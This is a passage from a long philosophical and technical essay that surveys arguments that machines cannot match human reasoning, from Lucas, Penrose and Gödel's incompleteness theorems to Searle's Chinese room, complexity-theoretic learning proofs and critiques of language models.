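Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and stated it more carefully in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). An algorithm is *sound* if everything it proves is true. In the later book, Penrose first concludes that mathematicians do not find mathematical truths by using an algorithm that they can know to be sound. Chalmers accepts this conclusion, and Penrose (1996) remarked that no one had disputed it in the nine commentaries he was answering in the journal *Psyche*. But mathematicians might be using a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound, so Penrose also has to show that this is implausible.

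He argued that such an algorithm would consist of axioms and rules, and that mathematicians would surely recognize the axioms they rely on as true and the rules as valid. Chalmers replied that the algorithm might be a simulation of a whole brain, or a neural network that takes in a statement and outputs "yes" or "no". There is always an equivalent set of axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the original system, and nobody could tell by inspecting them whether they were valid.

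Penrose also doubted that natural selection could have produced the algorithm. The algorithm would have to handle questions beyond the reach of standard set theory, and these didn't affect whether our ancestors survived. He thought selection had favored a general capacity to understand, which he took to be noncomputational. But if a general capacity that evolved for other purposes can extend to set theory, a computational one might too, so the evolutionary argument gives no reason to prefer Penrose's version.

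Penrose argued that if people built the algorithm instead, they would know the procedures that had produced it, however unfathomable the resulting mathematical robot became. The robot could learn these procedures and work out a formal system containing everything that robots of its kind would ever assert with full confidence. But to apply Gödel's theorem, it would also need to know that all those assertions were true, and knowing how a system came about doesn't establish that.

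Penrose replied to the point about human error that mathematicians can correct their mistakes against an ideal standard, and that he was discussing what they could perceive in principle. He allowed that it might seem reasonable to think of mathematicians as computational even if their ideal was not, but he asked how computational beings could even strive for such an ideal. One answer is that approximating something doesn't require being able to compute it fully. No program can decide for every program whether it halts, yet an ordinary computer can identify more and more of the ones that do by running them.

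### Penrose's new argument

Chalmers thought most commentators had missed a better argument in *Shadows of the Mind*. In a simplified form, a mathematician reasons as follows about a formal system *F*:

1. Suppose that *F* captures all my mathematical reasoning, or "I am *F*" for short.
2. My reasoning is sound, so *F* is sound.
3. Adding a truth to a sound system leaves it sound. So *F*′, which is *F* plus the statement "I am *F*", is sound as well.
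4. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of *F*′ is true.
5. By Gödel's theorem, *F*′ cannot prove that sentence.
6. But if I am *F*, then *F*′ captures everything I can see on that assumption. This is a contradiction, so I am not *F*.

The mathematician never has to inspect *F* and recognize it as sound, so the objections to the earlier arguments don't apply. Chalmers found no decisive refutation at first, but after discussions with Daryl McCullough he decided that the argument's weak point was the mathematician's certainty about being sound.

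Chalmers showed that being certain of one's own consistency leads to a contradiction by itself, even for a mind that is not a computer. Let *B*(*X*) mean that I believe *X* with complete certainty, and construct a sentence *G* that is true exactly when *B*(*G*) is false. If I believed *G*, I would know that I believed it, but I would also have to conclude that I did not. So if I am consistent, I don't believe *G*, which makes *G* true. I can follow this reasoning, so if I am also certain that I am consistent, I will conclude that *G* is true. But then I believe *G* and have contradicted myself. The derivation assumes that I can do arithmetic, draw simple inferences and know what I believe, but not that I am a machine. Penrose had blamed his contradiction on the supposition "I am *F*", but a similar contradiction arises without it.

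McCullough illustrated the point with the sentence "This sentence is not an unassailable belief of Roger Penrose." Everyone else can see that it is true if Penrose doesn't hold that belief, but he can't hold it without being wrong. Penrose called such sentences a travesty of his argument, which was about methods that mathematicians share, not his personal beliefs. His complaint about the wording is fair, but the example still shows that a thinker who can't assert a truth that others can see may reason as well as they do.

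In his 1996 reply, Penrose tried to escape Chalmers's contradiction by limiting the beliefs to statements that a particular computation never halts. He imagined a believer that asserts such a statement exactly when it is true. This believer could privately recognize its own soundness without contradiction, because Chalmers's sentence is about belief, not about whether a computation halts, and the believer would never have to judge it.

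The example shows only that a noncomputational mind could trust itself completely without contradiction. For a computational mind, the claim "I am consistent" is a statement that some computation never halts, and by Gödel's second theorem such a mind cannot prove it if it is true. Anyone who thinks people are machines will say that people may be sound but can't be certain of it. Penrose's argument requires that they be certain, and he has no independent evidence that they are.

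Logicians have also tried to restate the argument formally. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument*, found that it seems to use an unrestricted notion of truth, which makes its premises inconsistent. The usual restrictions on truth either break the reasoning or require assumptions that a defender of machines need not accept. The philosopher Peter Koellner built a formal system called DTK to avoid such paradoxes and concluded that two of Penrose's steps are illegitimate. *Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* defends both steps under a different interpretation but still finds the argument partly inconclusive. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* reports the most favorable result for Penrose. It describes a reasonable theory in which his overall strategy succeeds, but only because of a feature the paper calls pathological.

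### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion from his theorems in 1951. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner 2018) reconstructs his reasoning. Suppose some machine produces exactly the mathematical statements that an idealized human mind could prove, and that all of them are true. By the incompleteness theorems, there is a truth of arithmetic that the machine cannot produce. The human mind then can't prove it either, and can't disprove it, because the mind proves only true statements. So either the human mind surpasses every machine in mathematics, or some problems are absolutely unsolvable (no proof a human could conceive would settle them), or both.

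Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no problem is absolutely unsolvable, but he did not claim to have proved either. He acknowledged that people might be equivalent to a machine that could not fully understand its own workings, in which case they would mistake this inability for a lack of limits. He expected that someone would be able to prove the mind is not a machine after resolving the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth. Penrose's new argument runs into paradoxes of this kind.

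Koellner shows that the disjunction is provable in a formal framework with axioms for arithmetic, truth and what the idealized mind can prove. He also cites results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson which imply that nobody can prove in this framework that the mind surpasses every machine. The framework favors Lucas's side, since it assumes the idealized mind knows every truth of elementary logic. Most of these truths contain more symbols than there are fundamental particles in the observable universe, so this mind is very different from a living mathematician's. Actual people will never get anywhere near the limits Gödel was discussing, and whether a machine can match them is a separate question.

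### Physics that no computer can simulate

The noncomputable processes that Penrose attributes to the brain would need new physics. In his summary of *The Emperor's New Mind*, he places them in the gap between quantum and classical physics, where he thinks current understanding is incomplete. He later suggested that they involve quantum gravity in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells.

The theory Penrose has in mind does not exist yet. In 1996 he compared it to Einstein's theory of gravity, which replaced the foundations of Newton's theory but left nearly all its predictions the same. He accepted that no experiment could directly show that nature is noncomputable, so physicists would need a theory with noncomputable laws that passed other tests. Deutsch thought someone might refute his own principle in the same way. Chalmers sees little reason to expect such a theory if the arguments from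 Gödel fail.

Chalmers pointed out that even if such a theory arrived, an artificial device could in principle use the same physics. John McCarthy (1995), in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, read Penrose as claiming that nobody can construct artificial minds *without* new physics. Lucas was also more permissive than his reputation suggests. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* states that if he is correct, nobody could build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans, even in principle. But Lucas allowed that a sufficiently complicated system of valves and relays might answer Gödel's question correctly. He would then have said that its builders had created a mind, and stopped calling it a machine.

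### A program that an accurate checker cannot certify

A recent theorem gives Gödel's reasoning a more practical form. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider an AI system that tries to solve problems but may answer "don't know". They define three properties:

- The system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer. Abstaining does not count as wrong.
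- A group of people *trust* the system if they assume that it is accurate, for whatever reason.
- The system has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

This version of human-level reasoning is much stricter than matching a competent person across a range of tasks, because a system fails it if there is even one problem it can't solve. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can have all three properties.

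Suppose that a system *A* checks whether programs halt, and that it always answers "halts", "does not halt" or "don't know". Somebody writes a program with these instructions:

1. Ask *A* whether this program halts.
2. If *A* answers "halts", loop forever.
3. Otherwise, stop.

The program loops forever if *A* answers "halts" and stops if *A* answers "does not halt", so both answers are wrong. An accurate *A* therefore has to answer "don't know", and then the program stops. Anyone who trusts *A* can prove from these cases, without running the program, that it halts. *A* can't answer "halts", even if it can follow the same reasoning, because that answer would make the program loop.

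The full proof also covers systems that use randomness or sometimes run forever. It uses a program that takes as input another program, *P*, and a supposed record of *A* checking *P*. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict that *P* always halts, the program runs *P* on that same input and puts "Not" in front of the output. Otherwise it returns 0. If *A* is accurate, this program always halts, because it runs only programs that *A* has correctly certified. But if *A* certified the program itself, then the program, given its own code and the record of that certification, would have to output its own output with "Not" in front, which is impossible.

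Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version with a time limit. For any limit of *T* steps, there is a program that people who trust *A* can prove will not halt within the limit, and the length of their proof does not grow with *T*. *A* has to abstain on this program unless it runs for nearly *T* steps itself. If the limit is a trillion steps, *A* needs about a trillion steps to reach a conclusion that people can prove in a few lines. The problem remains even if *A* only has to estimate the probability of halting to within 0.25. If such an *A* always finishes, it abstains on some program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99.

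The people in these examples get their advantage by assuming, on trust, that *A* is accurate. Without that assumption, as in Putnam's objection, people can prove only that the program halts if *A* is accurate, and *A* could prove this too. If the assumption is wrong, the program may loop forever.

Another machine could make the same assumption and certify the program. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that developers could train a successor to *A* to do so, though a similar program could then be written about the successor. People have the same limitation. Suppose a device will switch itself off at noon unless Alice has predicted that it will, in which case it will run forever. If Alice never makes a wrong prediction, she can't predict either outcome. Bob, who trusts her, can predict that the device will switch off. That doesn't make him the better reasoner, because if the device depended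 on his prediction instead, Alice could predict the outcome and he couldn't.

Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior, and that an accurate, trusted system might still solve a vast number of problems. Their theorem is also compatible with a machine that has any two of the properties. A machine could match people on every problem and be trusted despite occasional mistakes, as human experts often are. It could also match them and be accurate without anyone assuming that it was accurate.

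The limit does matter to someone who wants a checker that never makes a mistake. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result from halting to harmful behavior, for checkers that always finish and do nothing harmful themselves. Such a checker will fail to clear some harmless programs, including some that people who fully trust the checker could prove harmless themselves.

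## The argument that human ability cannot be modelled or learned

Lucas and Penrose denied that a computer could do everything a mathematician's mind does. Other skeptics accept that the mind is a physical process but think nobody will build a machine to match it. Some argue that people can't describe the process well enough to reproduce it, and others that a machine could not learn human behavior from examples in any realistic amount of time.

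### Intelligence as a complex system

The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argued in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025) that human-level machines are mathematically impossible. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate the argument and answer two groups of critics, those who appeal to physics and those who appeal to test scores. They are strict materialists, so they don't attribute intelligence to anything outside physics. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

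1. Computers carry out algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
3. Nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
4. So no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

In this argument, a "complex" system is one that evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts and has no stable set of possible states. Its opposite is a "logic system", whose behavior can be described by explicit equations. Even an extremely complicated machine can be a logic system.

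The premise that nobody can model complex systems depends largely on the idea of ergodicity. A process is *ergodic* if following one case for long enough gives the same averages as looking at many cases at once. For example, rolling one fair die 10,000 times gives an average near 3.5, and so does rolling 10,000 fair dice once.

The formal definition starts with a rule *T* that moves a system from each state to the next without changing the overall probabilities of the states. A set of states is invariant if the system never enters or leaves it. The system is ergodic if every invariant set has probability 0 or 1, which means that it doesn't split into separate regions where some histories stay forever. George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that in an ergodic system, for any quantity *f* with a finite average and almost any starting state *x*,

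[*f*(*x*) + *f*(*Tx*) + … + *f*(*T*ⁿ⁻¹*x*)] / *n* → E[*f*] as *n* grows,

where E[*f*] is the average of *f* over all the states, weighted by their probabilities.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the failure of ergodicity with a gamble borrowed from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin toss multiplies the gambler's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a huge crowd of gamblers grows by 5 percent a round. But someone who plays for a long time wins about as often as they lose, and a win and a loss together multiply their wealth by 0.9. Their typical factor per round is the square root of 0.9, or about 0.95, so they lose about 5 percent a round. If everyone starts with $100, the expected wealth after 100 rounds is about $13,150, while the median gambler has about 52 cents. The average is high because a few players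 win enormous amounts, while about 86 percent of players lose money.

This matters for machine learning because a learning program adjusts itself to reduce its average error on a sample of past examples. The standard guarantee that it will do well on new examples assumes they come from the same fixed distribution as the sample. According to Landgrebe and Smith, human behavior and surroundings keep producing situations outside any past sample, so the guarantee never applies.

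But the gamble is easy to model. A fair coin and two multipliers describe it completely, and every figure above follows from them. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example doesn't generalize to real complex systems, which they think lack the recurrent patterns needed for mathematics. Their argument therefore depends on the lack of patterns, yet much of what people do by thinking is full of patterns, including grammar, arithmetic, tax law and chemistry. Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models have captured most of syntax.

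A process can also be non-ergodic without leaving its original distribution. Suppose someone secretly picks one of two coins with different biases and tosses it forever. The long-run share of heads depends on which coin was picked, so the process is not ergodic. But a program trained on both coins can identify the coin after enough tosses, and from then on it will predict as well as anyone could.

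When the world does change, past learning is no longer guaranteed to apply, but that is a much weaker result than showing that it cannot. The doctors who treated the first Covid-19 patients had no statistical guarantee that their training would carry over, but much of it did.

### The objections to simulating a brain

Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system seems to contradict this argument. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture, as Deutsch accepted, and that modern physics doesn't support it, because its models are incomplete and mostly fit artificial or idealized settings. But the incompleteness of these models is weak evidence that some part of nature can't be simulated, because physicists would be unable to model most of nature in detail even if the principle were true.

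Landgrebe and Smith also object that a simulation needs the brain's exact starting state and the equations that govern the brain. This means specifying roughly 10^26 interacting particles, along with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody will ever measure all that, but an emulation that tracked neurons rather than particles might need far less.

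They hold that the models cannot be obtained in practice, and they write that this view is compatible with simulation in principle. They do not claim that the brain's behavior would be uncomputable if somebody had the equations and the starting state. So in the terms used here, they deny that human-level machines are feasible, although they call them impossible.

Their remaining objection is that even an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce only one of the paths a non-ergodic system might take, and would not predict what happens in an open environment. But brains don't predict their environment exactly either. An emulated chemist would need to respond to a surprising result about as well as the original chemist would, but wouldn't need to foresee it.

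### Whether a machine needs a model of the brain

Even if nobody ever has an adequate model of the brain, machines may still be able to match human results, because doing so doesn't always require such a model. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any person, and its designers didn't need a theory of how people multiply.

The computer scientist William Rapaport makes this the center of his critique, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He distinguishes producing the same outputs as a person from producing them by the same internal steps, and he thinks most AI researchers want only the outputs. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that a ladder is the only way to get to the moon and that no ladder can be long enough.

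Calculators would not impress Landgrebe and Smith, because they reserve the word "intelligence" for something else. A brain, they write, can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that is what they think machines can't do. But if no adequate model of such processes exists, the brain must be coping without one. If one physical system can do this, they need a reason why no manufactured system could. (It is also odd to call the brain unprepared, since it has hundreds of millions of years of evolution and a childhood behind it.)

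They might say that evolution built the brain, whereas engineers have to work from a model that predicts how their product will behave. But engineers often build things with much less knowledge than that. Rapaport notes that the book counts steam engines and computers among the systems that mathematics can't fully analyze, and people built both. The developers of a neural network usually have no theory of the finished product and don't need one. They choose its general design and a training procedure, and training then sets the billions of numbers that determine what the network does.

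Rapaport also separates two meanings of "cannot". It can mean that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modeling complex systems, or that no such method could exist. The book claims the second, the same kind of impossibility as Turing's result that no program can decide for every program whether it halts. But Turing proved his result, and Rapaport finds no proof in the book, only a survey of existing methods that fall short. Landgrebe and Smith cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to support their claim that better mathematics will never arrive. Rapaport answers that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus, yet their descendants invented it.

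Rapaport also thinks the book sets the standard too high. For example, it requires self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that only a mathematical proof could provide, whereas he would ask whether they have fewer serious accidents than human drivers do. He borrows the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's point that every model leaves out most of the world, and that thinking works only because it does the same, since someone who tried to take account of everything would never act.

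The pair replied that they had never demanded perfection. Nobody understands how a foraging parrot masters a situation it has not met before, they wrote, so nobody has any idea how to build an emulation of intelligence at any level of exactness. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about perfection, but present ignorance doesn't establish that such an emulation is impossible. The reply also assumes again that builders have to understand a capacity before they can produce it.

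Landgrebe and Smith wrote in their book that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. Rapaport pointed out that by 2023 ChatGPT arguably did respond that way, though he denied that it understood what it was writing. Their claim was only about producing appropriate responses, so they were at least much too confident, whether or not ChatGPT understood.

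Landgrebe and Smith now argue that the impressive test scores developers report are due in large part to leaked questions and badly built tests, though they concede that faulty tests don't prove machines incapable. They predict that machines will fail if testers keep renewing the questions, because machines can't cope with sequences of text that were absent from their training. This prediction is too vague to test. Almost any paragraph typed into a chatbot is a new sequence, and chatbots often handle it well. The prediction needs a measure of how new a problem is, fixed before the test. If a machine then matched competent people on problems that were new by that measure, that would be strong evidence against the argument.

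### Relevance and the body

An older argument is that machines lack a sense of what matters. Dreyfus made it in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), when most AI researchers were writing programs that stored facts and followed explicit rules. A person who smells smoke during a meeting ignores the agenda, the color of the chairs and nearly everything else they know. A program with a large store of facts has to pick out the few that bear on the situation. If it uses rules for this, it needs further rules for when those rules apply, and there is no obvious place to stop. Dreyfus thought that people avoid this regress because they have bodies, needs and practiced skills, so some things stand out to them.

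This was a good criticism of programs built from rules, and writing out common sense as a list of facts proved as hard as Dreyfus expected. The criticism is less damaging to neural networks, which learn what is relevant from examples rather than from explicit rules. Dreyfus took networks more seriously, but he doubted that one would generalize as people do unless it had a humanlike body and humanlike needs.

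The biologist Johannes Jaeger and colleagues defend a more radical version in *Naturalizing Relevance Realization* (2024). They argue that an algorithm operates in a "small world", where somebody has already specified the possible inputs and what counts as a solution. Organisms live in a "large world" of ill-defined problems, and have to work out what the problem is before any rule can help. Jaeger and colleagues deny that an algorithm could do this. They think organisms can because they must constantly rebuild themselves to stay alive, and so have something at stake.

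That may well be why anything matters to a living thing, but it is harder to see why good results should depend on it. A lawyer can draft a sound will for a stranger whose family and money mean nothing to her, because she has learned what tends to matter in wills. A machine could learn some of this from records of what people have treated as relevant. Whether it could also tell what matters in a situation unlike anything on record is an empirical question.

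Simulation also poses a problem for the argument made by Jaeger and colleagues. Anyone who holds that no computation can determine what is relevant must either reject Deutsch's principle or say that a simulated organism would behave just like a real one and still lack the capacity to determine relevance. The second answer gives up the claim that a computer cannot match the organism's performance.

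If a machine does need a body, builders can supply one, as Chalmers pointed out. Rapaport takes up Turing's related suggestion that people might have to raise a machine from something like childhood. Landgrebe and Smith think that would fail too. They think machines can't acquire practical intelligence, the know-how that operates below consciousness, because nobody could ever provide the training data. People can't write down most of their know-how, but a robot can record its own movements and their results, so there can be data without a written description.

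### The theorem about learning from data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientists Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest and their colleagues concede much more to the other side. They assume for the sake of argument that thinking is computation, so that some program does behave like a person. But they deny that anyone can find such a program by training on data in a feasible amount of time.

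They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has error-free data and free use of any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Each situation *s* is a string of *n* bits. Out of a finite set *B* of possible behaviors, a smaller set *B*ₛ contains the ones that people might display in that situation. Ingenia can draw examples of situations paired with human behavior, and has to find a program *A*, no longer than a given limit *K*, for which

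Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*).

The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. For example, if 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviors are humanlike, guessing succeeds 1 percent of the time. The program has to beat that rate by a margin *ε*(*n*), which may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. The learning method doesn't have to work every time, and its chance of success may shrink in the same way.

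This is an extremely low standard for "humanlike", but van Rooij and colleagues claim that no tractable method (one whose running time grows only as a fixed power of *n*) can meet it.

The argument is by reduction, which means showing that a fast solution to Ingenia's problem would also solve a problem known to be hard, here one called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is strings of bits, each labeled 0 or 1, with a promise that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of at most *k* bits predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does more than negligibly better than a coin toss. The task is to determine which.

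The two cases can be hard to tell apart even though they are very different, because a short program can scramble its input so well, as a good cipher does, that its labels look like coin tosses to anyone without the key. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that telling them apart is NP-hard. A fast method for doing so would therefore yield fast methods for a huge class of scheduling, routing and design problems, for which nobody has yet found any. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

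Now suppose that some fast method *M* does solve Ingenia's problem. It could also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, as follows:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviors, and give them to *M*.
2. Test the program that *M* produces on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this a number of times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, answer that none does.

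When a perfect program exists, at least one of *M*'s attempts will very probably find a program that beats chance. When none exists, *M* cannot find one that beats chance. So the procedure is fast and nearly always right, which contradicts the hardness of Perfect-vs-Chance.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks humanlike in loose tests but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They extend the conclusion to single capacities such as language and perception, which they consider just as open-ended as the whole mind. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, because fast methods for making the pieces and joining them would amount to a fast method for making the whole.

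### What the proof leaves out

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy found the gap and described it in the preprint *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). He points to the step in which *M* receives the strings and labels. *M* was supposed to be a method for learning human behavior, but the proof gives it data that may have nothing to do with people. A method might work very well on human behavior and fail on a cipher.

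The proof does work if Ingenia needs a single method that succeeds on data from any source a computer can sample efficiently. But then the theorem is about learning arbitrary patterns. Computer scientists already accepted that no fast method learns every pattern a fast program can produce, and Guerzhoy cites Leslie Valiant's 1984 work on this.

Because the proof uses no facts about people, someone could replace "human behavior" with almost anything. Guerzhoy substitutes the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by what they depict. The same steps would then "prove" that no fast method can learn to classify those photographs, although Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network that did it well in 2012. Someone might reply that ImageNet might be intractable and the network lucky, so he also gives a simpler task, sorting images by whether their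 average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The argument would also imply that no fast method can learn this task, which is obviously easy to learn.

Guerzhoy notes that van Rooij and her coauthors consider it somewhat important that their data sources are not completely arbitrary, since a computer has to be able to sample from them efficiently. This requirement excludes too little, because a source that produced ungrammatical gibberish no human would say could still meet it.

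Human behavior has a lot of structure that the proof leaves out. In records of people playing chess, for instance, almost every move is legal. Every learning method also has an *inductive bias*, a built-in tendency to find some patterns more readily than others. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet had a design that suits natural images. No method has a bias that suits every possible source of data, but Ingenia only needs one that suits human behavior.

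People can carry out a cipher by hand, so a defender of the argument could say that human behavior contains scrambled patterns too. Guerzhoy answers that people do this with pen and paper. The pattern may be much easier to learn if the data include what they wrote down along the way. If the data leave out a secret key, other people couldn't predict the result either, so a machine's failure to predict it doesn't show that the machine is less able than a person.

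Van Rooij and her coauthors also proved the wrong kind of result for the conclusion they drew. NP-hardness is a property of a whole family of problems, and human behavior is a single case. They grant that some program behaves like a person. A "method" that ignored all the data and printed that program would be very fast. Nobody knows what to print, but a theorem about how running times grow can't show that this ignorance is permanent.

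Children are further evidence that this case is not hopeless. If thinking is computation, a child's brain is a computational system that learns to behave like a person from a few years of patchy and confusing experience. Evolution gave it a great deal of inborn structure, which acts as an inductive bias. Engineers may never find a bias as good, but children would show that one exists.

### Hard in the worst case and hard in practice

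Guerzhoy compares the mistake to a familiar one about the satisfiability problem, which is to assume that a particular case is hard because some cases are. The problem is to choose "true" or "false" for each of many variables so that every condition on a list holds. It is NP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest in a large class of problems and that nobody knows a method that is fast on every list. But there is a method that is fast on every list whose conditions each mention only two variables.

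The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, addresses a related claim, that computational complexity will keep AI weak. In a Hacker News discussion of the essay, one commenter observed that many problems are NP-hard in the worst case but much easier on average, and gave the example of the traveling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour of a set of places. In 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found a tour of 85,900 locations and proved it was the shortest, although the number of possible tours has more than 380,000 digits.

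Accepting approximate answers, a common way around hard problems, would not help Ingenia, because the theorem also covers programs that barely beat chance. Ingenia's hope is that human behavior is not one of the worst cases. The mathematics does not guarantee this, since some problems are hard in typical cases too, including those that good ciphers rely on. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behavior is tractable to learn. He thinks a proof that it is intractable would need to define "humanlike" with mathematical precision and account for learning methods whose biases happen to suit people.

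Van Rooij and Guest have continued to warn against treating AI models as explanations of the mind. In 2026 Radboud University, where they work, reported this warning with a comparison to tide tables, which people used to predict the tides long before they knew what caused them. The point about explanation is fair, but the example also shows that performance can come before explanation. Sailors got useful predictions from the tables, and a machine might likewise match human results without teaching anyone how the mind works.

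A more modest objection remains after these replies, that learning to reason as well as humans would take more data than anyone could collect. Guerzhoy (2026) distinguishes this objection from arguments that some relevant task is uncomputable, such as Penrose's, and arguments that it is intractable. The data objection doesn't depend on a theorem about ciphers, and it could be true even if human reasoning is computable and training would be fast. But nobody has derived how much data human-level reasoning requires, and the amount would depend on the learner's inductive bias. The relevant evidence is how quickly a system's errors on unfamiliar problems fall as its data and design improve, and whether they stop falling while people still do better.

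## Whether today's systems reason, and what their results show

Most of the evidence about today's machines comes from *large language models*, neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next *token* (a word or part of a word). These models write programs, answer exam questions and, more recently, prove theorems. Some philosophers would not call this reasoning no matter how good the results were. Others would judge the models by their results but disagree about what those results are.

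### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) gives the best-known argument against counting good output as thought. He was responding to claims about programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about simple stories. In one story, a man is served a burned hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether he ate it, people answer that he didn't, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's programs could answer such questions too, and some researchers inferred that the programs literally understood the stories.

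Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He recognizes the Chinese symbols only by their shapes, and he uses the rules to choose which symbols to hand out in response to those that come in. He doesn't know that the incoming symbols are a story and questions about it, or that the ones he hands out are answers. Suppose the rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

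Searle argued against "strong AI", the view that the right program is enough to give a computer a mind. He accepted that machines can think, since he considered people to be thinking machines. But he held that brains produce understanding through their particular physical powers, which a simulation may lack. He extended this argument to brain emulation by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The system produces the right answers, but Searle thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together understood them.

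According to the *systems reply*, the man is only one part of a larger system, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know which symbol meant "hamburger".

This answer assumes that if a process in Searle's head understands something, Searle must understand it too. McCarthy rejected that assumption in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He called the man Mr. Hyde and the process Dr. Jekyll, and argued that Jekyll might understand Chinese even though Hyde did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a similar reply by Copeland, who observed that parts of a person's brain solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball,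 whether or not the person can solve them.

Searle objected that the only reason to believe in a second mind is that the answers are good, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. This is fair, but his own evidence is no better. He concludes there is no second mind because he isn't aware of one, but he might be unaware of it even if it existed.

### What would follow if Searle were right

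Searle's Chinese room argument matters for whether machines have minds, and so for whether anyone could owe them moral consideration, but much less for their practical value. Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so a customer who wanted a letter translated would be served just as well. He accepted this in a 2014 review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, where he asked who would care whether a computer that flew airplanes or won at chess was conscious.

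Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, quotes Searle's claim that superintelligent computers rising up to kill people is "not a real danger", because they would have no real motivation or agency. A post on Oxford University Press's blog replies that this doesn't follow even if the Chinese room argument succeeds. A chess program with no desire to win still chooses moves that lead to checkmate. Likewise, if a machine chose actions that led to people's deaths, those people would die whether or not its malice was real. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, criticizes Searle's review for barely engaging with Bostrom's ideas.

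Consciousness might matter to value or risk if some task required it, because a machine without it would fail at that task. Tests could detect that failure, but they find none in the Chinese room thought experiment.

### "It's just predicting the next word"

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) reject a more common dismissal, that language models can't be thinking because they only predict the next token. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, they call this "Justaism", a label from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. They answer that evolution rewards leaving descendants, so by the same reasoning people are "just next-child producers". A simple goal can produce a complicated system if complicated abilities help to achieve it. To predict what follows any sum, such as "48,317 plus 26,954 equals", a system has to be able to add, because no training text contains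 every sum.

The description is also out of date. Most current models go through further training after they learn to predict text, and some of that training uses rewards for correct answers.

The comparison with evolution shows that a simple training goal doesn't rule out thinking. It doesn't show that training has produced any, since evolution also produced animals that don't think, such as jellyfish, and Hussain and his coauthors don't claim that it has. They exempt Searle from their criticism because he argues for a specific difference between manipulating symbols and grasping their meaning. They also criticize the claim that thought is by definition human, which would settle the question without any research. They want critics to name the ability that models supposedly lack and to apply the same test to people.

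### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported an experiment of roughly this kind in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). They tested *reasoning models*, which are language models that write out long intermediate working before they answer, on four puzzles that could be made harder without changing the rules. They chose puzzles over published mathematics tests partly because the models' training data might have included the tests.

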